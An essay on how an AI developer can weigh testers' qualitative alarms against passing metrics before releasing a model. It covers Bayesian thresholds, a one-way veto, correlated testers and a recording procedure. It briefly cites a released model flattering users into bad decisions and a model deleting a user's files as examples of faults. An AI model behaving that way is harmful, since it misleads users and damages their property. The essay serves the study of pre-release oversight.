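### An invented case

Suppose a developer had to decide whether to release each of 1,000 models, all with good metrics. Forty of them (4%) have a serious fault that the metrics missed, such as flattering people into bad decisions. The testers raise an alarm about 60% of the faulty models and 15% of the sound ones.

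| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 144 | 14.3% |
| No alarm | 16 | 816 | 1.9% |

Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and releasing a faulty model does 20. Assume for now that a delay always gives the developer time to find and fix the fault. If the chance of a fault is p, releasing the model does 20p units of harm on average, so delaying does less harm whenever p is above 5%.

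Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. In *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, Sox describes patients who may have a clot in the lungs but are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many physicians would start treatment if the chance of a clot were only 5% to 10%. Sox adds that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. The testers' alarms meet this requirement, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 4% to 14%.

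The 4% doesn't need to be exact, because with testers this accurate, an alarm would justify a delay if at least 1.3% of models with good metrics were faulty.

### If impressions yield

If the metrics alone decide, the developer releases all 1,000 models, including the 40 faulty ones, at a cost of 800 units.

The best argument for this policy is that neither noise nor wishful thinking can change the decision. Suppose the testers instead raised an alarm about half of all sound models. Only 24 of their 504 alarms would be about faulty models, so the chance of a fault after an alarm would be 4.8%, which would no longer justify a delay. A developer that still delayed after every alarm would lose 824 units, more than if it had no testers.

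The developer might also do better by raising the pass mark than by listening to testers. Suppose that 600 of the models passed comfortably, of which 6 are faulty, and 400 passed narrowly, of which 34 are faulty. Each model that passed narrowly has an 8.5% chance of being faulty, so the developer should hold back all 400. That reduces the total loss from 800 units to 520.

But a higher pass mark helps only if the metrics are related to the fault, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured GPT-4o's flattery.

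### If impressions supplement the metrics

A developer can use both the margin by which each model passed and the testers' alarms to sort the models into four groups. The table shows the chance that a model in each group has a fault.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed comfortably | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Passed narrowly | 27.1% | 4.2% |

Only models that passed narrowly and also caused an alarm are above the 5% threshold. The developer delays these 75 models and releases the rest, about 20 of which are faulty, for a total loss of 467 units. An alarm can delay one model but not another because their metrics give them different starting points.

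This policy also works best when the testers are poor. If they raised alarms about half of the sound models, the calculation would give their opinion too little weight to change any decision. The developer would hold back all the models that narrowly passed, at a loss of 520 units.

These results depend on knowing the fault rate in each group and on the assumption that the testers are equally accurate about comfortable and narrow passes. Sox says that researchers seldom check the same assumption when doctors use one test after another.

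Testers who know that a model barely passed will probably be more worried about it, so their worry partly repeats information already in the score. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan warn that including the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the estimate.

### The one-way veto

A *one-way veto* is a limited form of override in which testers' impressions can stop a release but can never justify releasing a model that scored badly. In the example, the developer delays all 168 models that caused an alarm and releases 16 faulty ones.

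| Policy | Delays | Faulty models released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics decide, current pass mark | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| Metrics decide, higher pass mark | 400 | 6 | 520 |
| One-way veto, current pass mark | 168 | 16 | 488 |
| Impressions supplement the metrics | 75 | 20 | 467 |

The veto does badly if one only counts correct decisions. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. Releasing every model is right 96% of the time, while following the testers is right only 84% of the time, with six out of seven alarms being false.

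The veto is worthwhile only because a faulty release costs so much more than a delay. Every seven alarms cause seven delays and prevent one faulty release, so the veto saves money if a faulty release costs more than seven delays. If a faulty release cost only as much as five delays, the veto would cost 248 units and ignoring the testers would cost 200. If it cost more than 52 delays, the developer should delay even the models that the testers liked.

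The false alarm rate matters just as much. If testers have a 60% chance of catching a fault, the veto saves money compared with releasing everything only if they object to fewer than 47.5% of sound models. So whether OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals is worthwhile depends partly on how often its testers object to sound models.

Testers can set a strict threshold for objecting to a release or a lenient one, at which they object more readily. Swets and colleagues illustrate the same choice with mammograms. At a strict threshold, a radiologist might detect 80% of cancers and wrongly suspect cancer in 20% of healthy women. At a lenient one, she might detect 95% and wrongly suspect cancer in 50%. If AI testers had those rates, the developer would lose 384 units at the strict threshold and 558 at the lenient one. The lenient threshold would be better only if a faulty release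 were worse than 49 delays.

Under a one-way veto, testers can block a release but can't clear a model that failed the test, because a failure can make a model so suspect that their approval isn't enough. If 30% of the models that failed were faulty, one that raised no alarm among the testers would still have a 17% chance of being faulty. Approval could justify a release only if fewer than about 10% of the models that failed were faulty. That might be true for a developer with a very strict test, and a one-way veto would then cause some needless delays.

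Letting praise excuse a bad score also creates a practical problem. If each tester independently approves 40% of faulty models, a manager who asks five of them about a faulty model has a 92% chance of finding at least one who approves it.

### Ten testers are not ten witnesses

Suppose the rates of 60% and 15%, which have so far described the testing team as a whole, apply to each tester separately. One alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by four (60% divided by 15%), from 1:24 to 4:24, a 14% chance. If three testers raise the alarm independently, the odds become 64:24, a 73% chance. If two of the three are only repeating what the first told them, the chance is still 14%.

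With ten independent testers, a developer that delayed a model whenever at least four objected would catch about 95% of the faulty models and delay only 5% of the sound ones, at a total cost of about 130 units. If all ten always agreed, they would be worth no more than one tester, and the cost would be 488 units.

Giving each of ten independent testers a veto would waste this advantage. At least one tester would object in 80% of cases where the model is sound, and the developer would lose 811 units. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, similarly found that in simulated job interviews, three interviewers who averaged their ratings hired slightly better people than three who each had a veto, because vetoes in effect make the decision depend on the lowest of three noisy ratings.

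Real testers are somewhere between independent and identical. As Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of n testers have an average correlation of r, averaging their ratings is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent testers. Ten testers with a correlation of .40 are worth about 2.2. Adding more soon stops helping. By a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), it takes six such testers to equal two independent ones, and no number of them can equal three.

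The correlation can be that high even among judges who never communicate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine AI models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies, so a developer can't get independent opinions just by using other companies' models as judges.

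Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six independent judges on the same kinds of task. Colleagues who discuss a model every day are probably less independent than those ten people were.

Discussion may make the problem worse. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) found, in an experiment with 144 people, that even mild social influence could make a group's combined estimates less useful. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) disputes this, citing earlier research in which people improved their estimates after seeing a statistical summary of the group's answers or the arguments for those answers. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd*, the evidence still conflicts. A developer can avoid settling the question by recording each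 tester's opinion before the testers talk and keeping both the original and revised ratings.

Private ratings don't remove biases that testers already share. Arbuzov calculates that if similar training makes twelve judges' biases correlate .90, averaging their ratings reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging still cancels most of their random errors, so the group becomes more confident while staying nearly as biased as one person. A developer whose ten testers are all programmers would therefore gain more from replacing a few of them with teachers or nurses than from hiring ten more programmers.

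### Recording and scoring impressions

The following procedure would let a developer use testers' impressions and find out how good those impressions are. It borrows from structured interviews and forensic science, and no developer is known to have tried all of it.

1. **Set the rules before testing starts.** The developer lists the qualities to rate, such as flattery and honesty about mistakes. It also decides how many testers must object to cause a delay, and how much worse a faulty release is than a delay.
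2. **Testers work alone and rate each quality separately.** They don't see the metrics or one another's ratings. *Biased and Biasing* describes a similar rule for forensic examiners, who study the evidence from a crime before they see anything about the suspect. The FBI put more emphasis on this order after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, partly through circular reasoning.
3. **Testers compare the model with earlier ones.** "More flattering than the last two versions" is clearer than "quite flattering". Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe a venture capital firm that rates company founders this way, by comparing them with a list of founders it already knows.
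4. **The overall rating comes last.** Each tester gives the probability of a serious fault and says whether to delay. Kahneman and his colleagues make an exception for a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud at a company that a board wants to buy. A tester who sees the model delete a user's files should likewise report it immediately.
5. **Anyone who objects writes down a reason.** It should include the conversation that caused concern and a guess about when the behavior will happen again.
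6. **The developer runs a targeted test for each alarm.** If the tester thinks the model praises bad plans when users sound upset, the developer tries a few hundred bad plans with upset and calm users.
7. **The team compares the ratings with the metrics and applies its rules.** Testers may now talk and change their minds, but the original ratings stay on record.
8. **The developer logs every rating and later scores it.** The log includes testers who raised no alarm, because the developer needs to count misses as well as hits. The people who look for faults after release shouldn't know what the testers predicted.

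The written reason matters because a delay helps only if the developer can find the fault. In the example, an alarm means a 14% chance of a fault, so a delay is worthwhile only if it leads to a fix for at least 35% of the faulty models.

A targeted test gives the developer a middle option between releasing the model at once and delaying it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer recommended a similar option for doctors. They calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one.

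Suppose a targeted test costs a tenth as much as a delay and gives the right answer nine times in ten, for faulty and sound models alike. If the developer tests all 168 models that caused an alarm and delays only those that fail, the number of delays falls from 168 to 36 and the total cost from 488 units to 421. A model that passes has a 1.8% chance of being faulty. But if the test found only half of the faults, a model that passed would have an 8.5% chance of being faulty, and the developer should still delay it.

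### Cost, pressure and scarce releases

The ratings should add little to the work testers already do, but the targeted tests will probably take more time, especially if a fault appears only in long tasks. Kahneman and his colleagues report that the venture capital firm found its structured meetings saved time. They add that the firm believed it had made several better investments, but that it will take years to measure the effect.

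Pressure to release a model raises a more serious objection, because it can defeat the procedure without anyone breaking a rule. If managers decide after an alarm that a faulty release is only five times as bad as a delay, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and they can dismiss a 14% chance of a fault. Fixing this ratio in advance makes this harder, but managers under pressure may still choose a convenient figure.

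Testers may also keep quiet if they expect colleagues to blame them for a delay. Suppose they report only half of their alarms, for faulty and sound models alike. The veto then saves 156 units instead of 312, compared with releasing everything. The chance of a fault after an alarm is still 14%, so a developer that checked only whether alarms were right would not notice that half were missing. Collecting a private probability from every tester makes it harder to keep quiet. Fear of blame could also have the opposite effect: testers who worry more about missing a fault may object to so many sound models that the veto no longer saves money.

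The hardest problem is that a developer makes too few releases to learn how often its testers are right. With five major updates a year, roughly OpenAI's pace with GPT-4o, and a 4% fault rate, a developer would produce one faulty model every five years. Estimating the testers' 60% detection rate with a standard error of ten percentage points would take 24 faulty models, or about 120 years of releases.

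The developer can learn the false alarm rate much sooner. Among 20 sound models, or about four years of releases, good testers would object to about three and jumpy ones to about ten. The targeted tests help here too, because the developer releases many of the models that testers objected to and can see how they behave.

Developers could also get more data from smaller predictions about each release and from tests with known answers. Arbuzov notes that agreement among judges can't reveal a bias they all share, but repeated judgments of cases with known answers can. A developer could train 20 versions of a model with deliberate faults, mix them with 20 sound versions and have testers judge all 40 without knowing which were faulty. This would measure the detection rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and would take weeks instead of a century. However, the developer would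 have chosen the faults, so the rate might be a poor guide to how well testers notice a fault that nobody has thought of.
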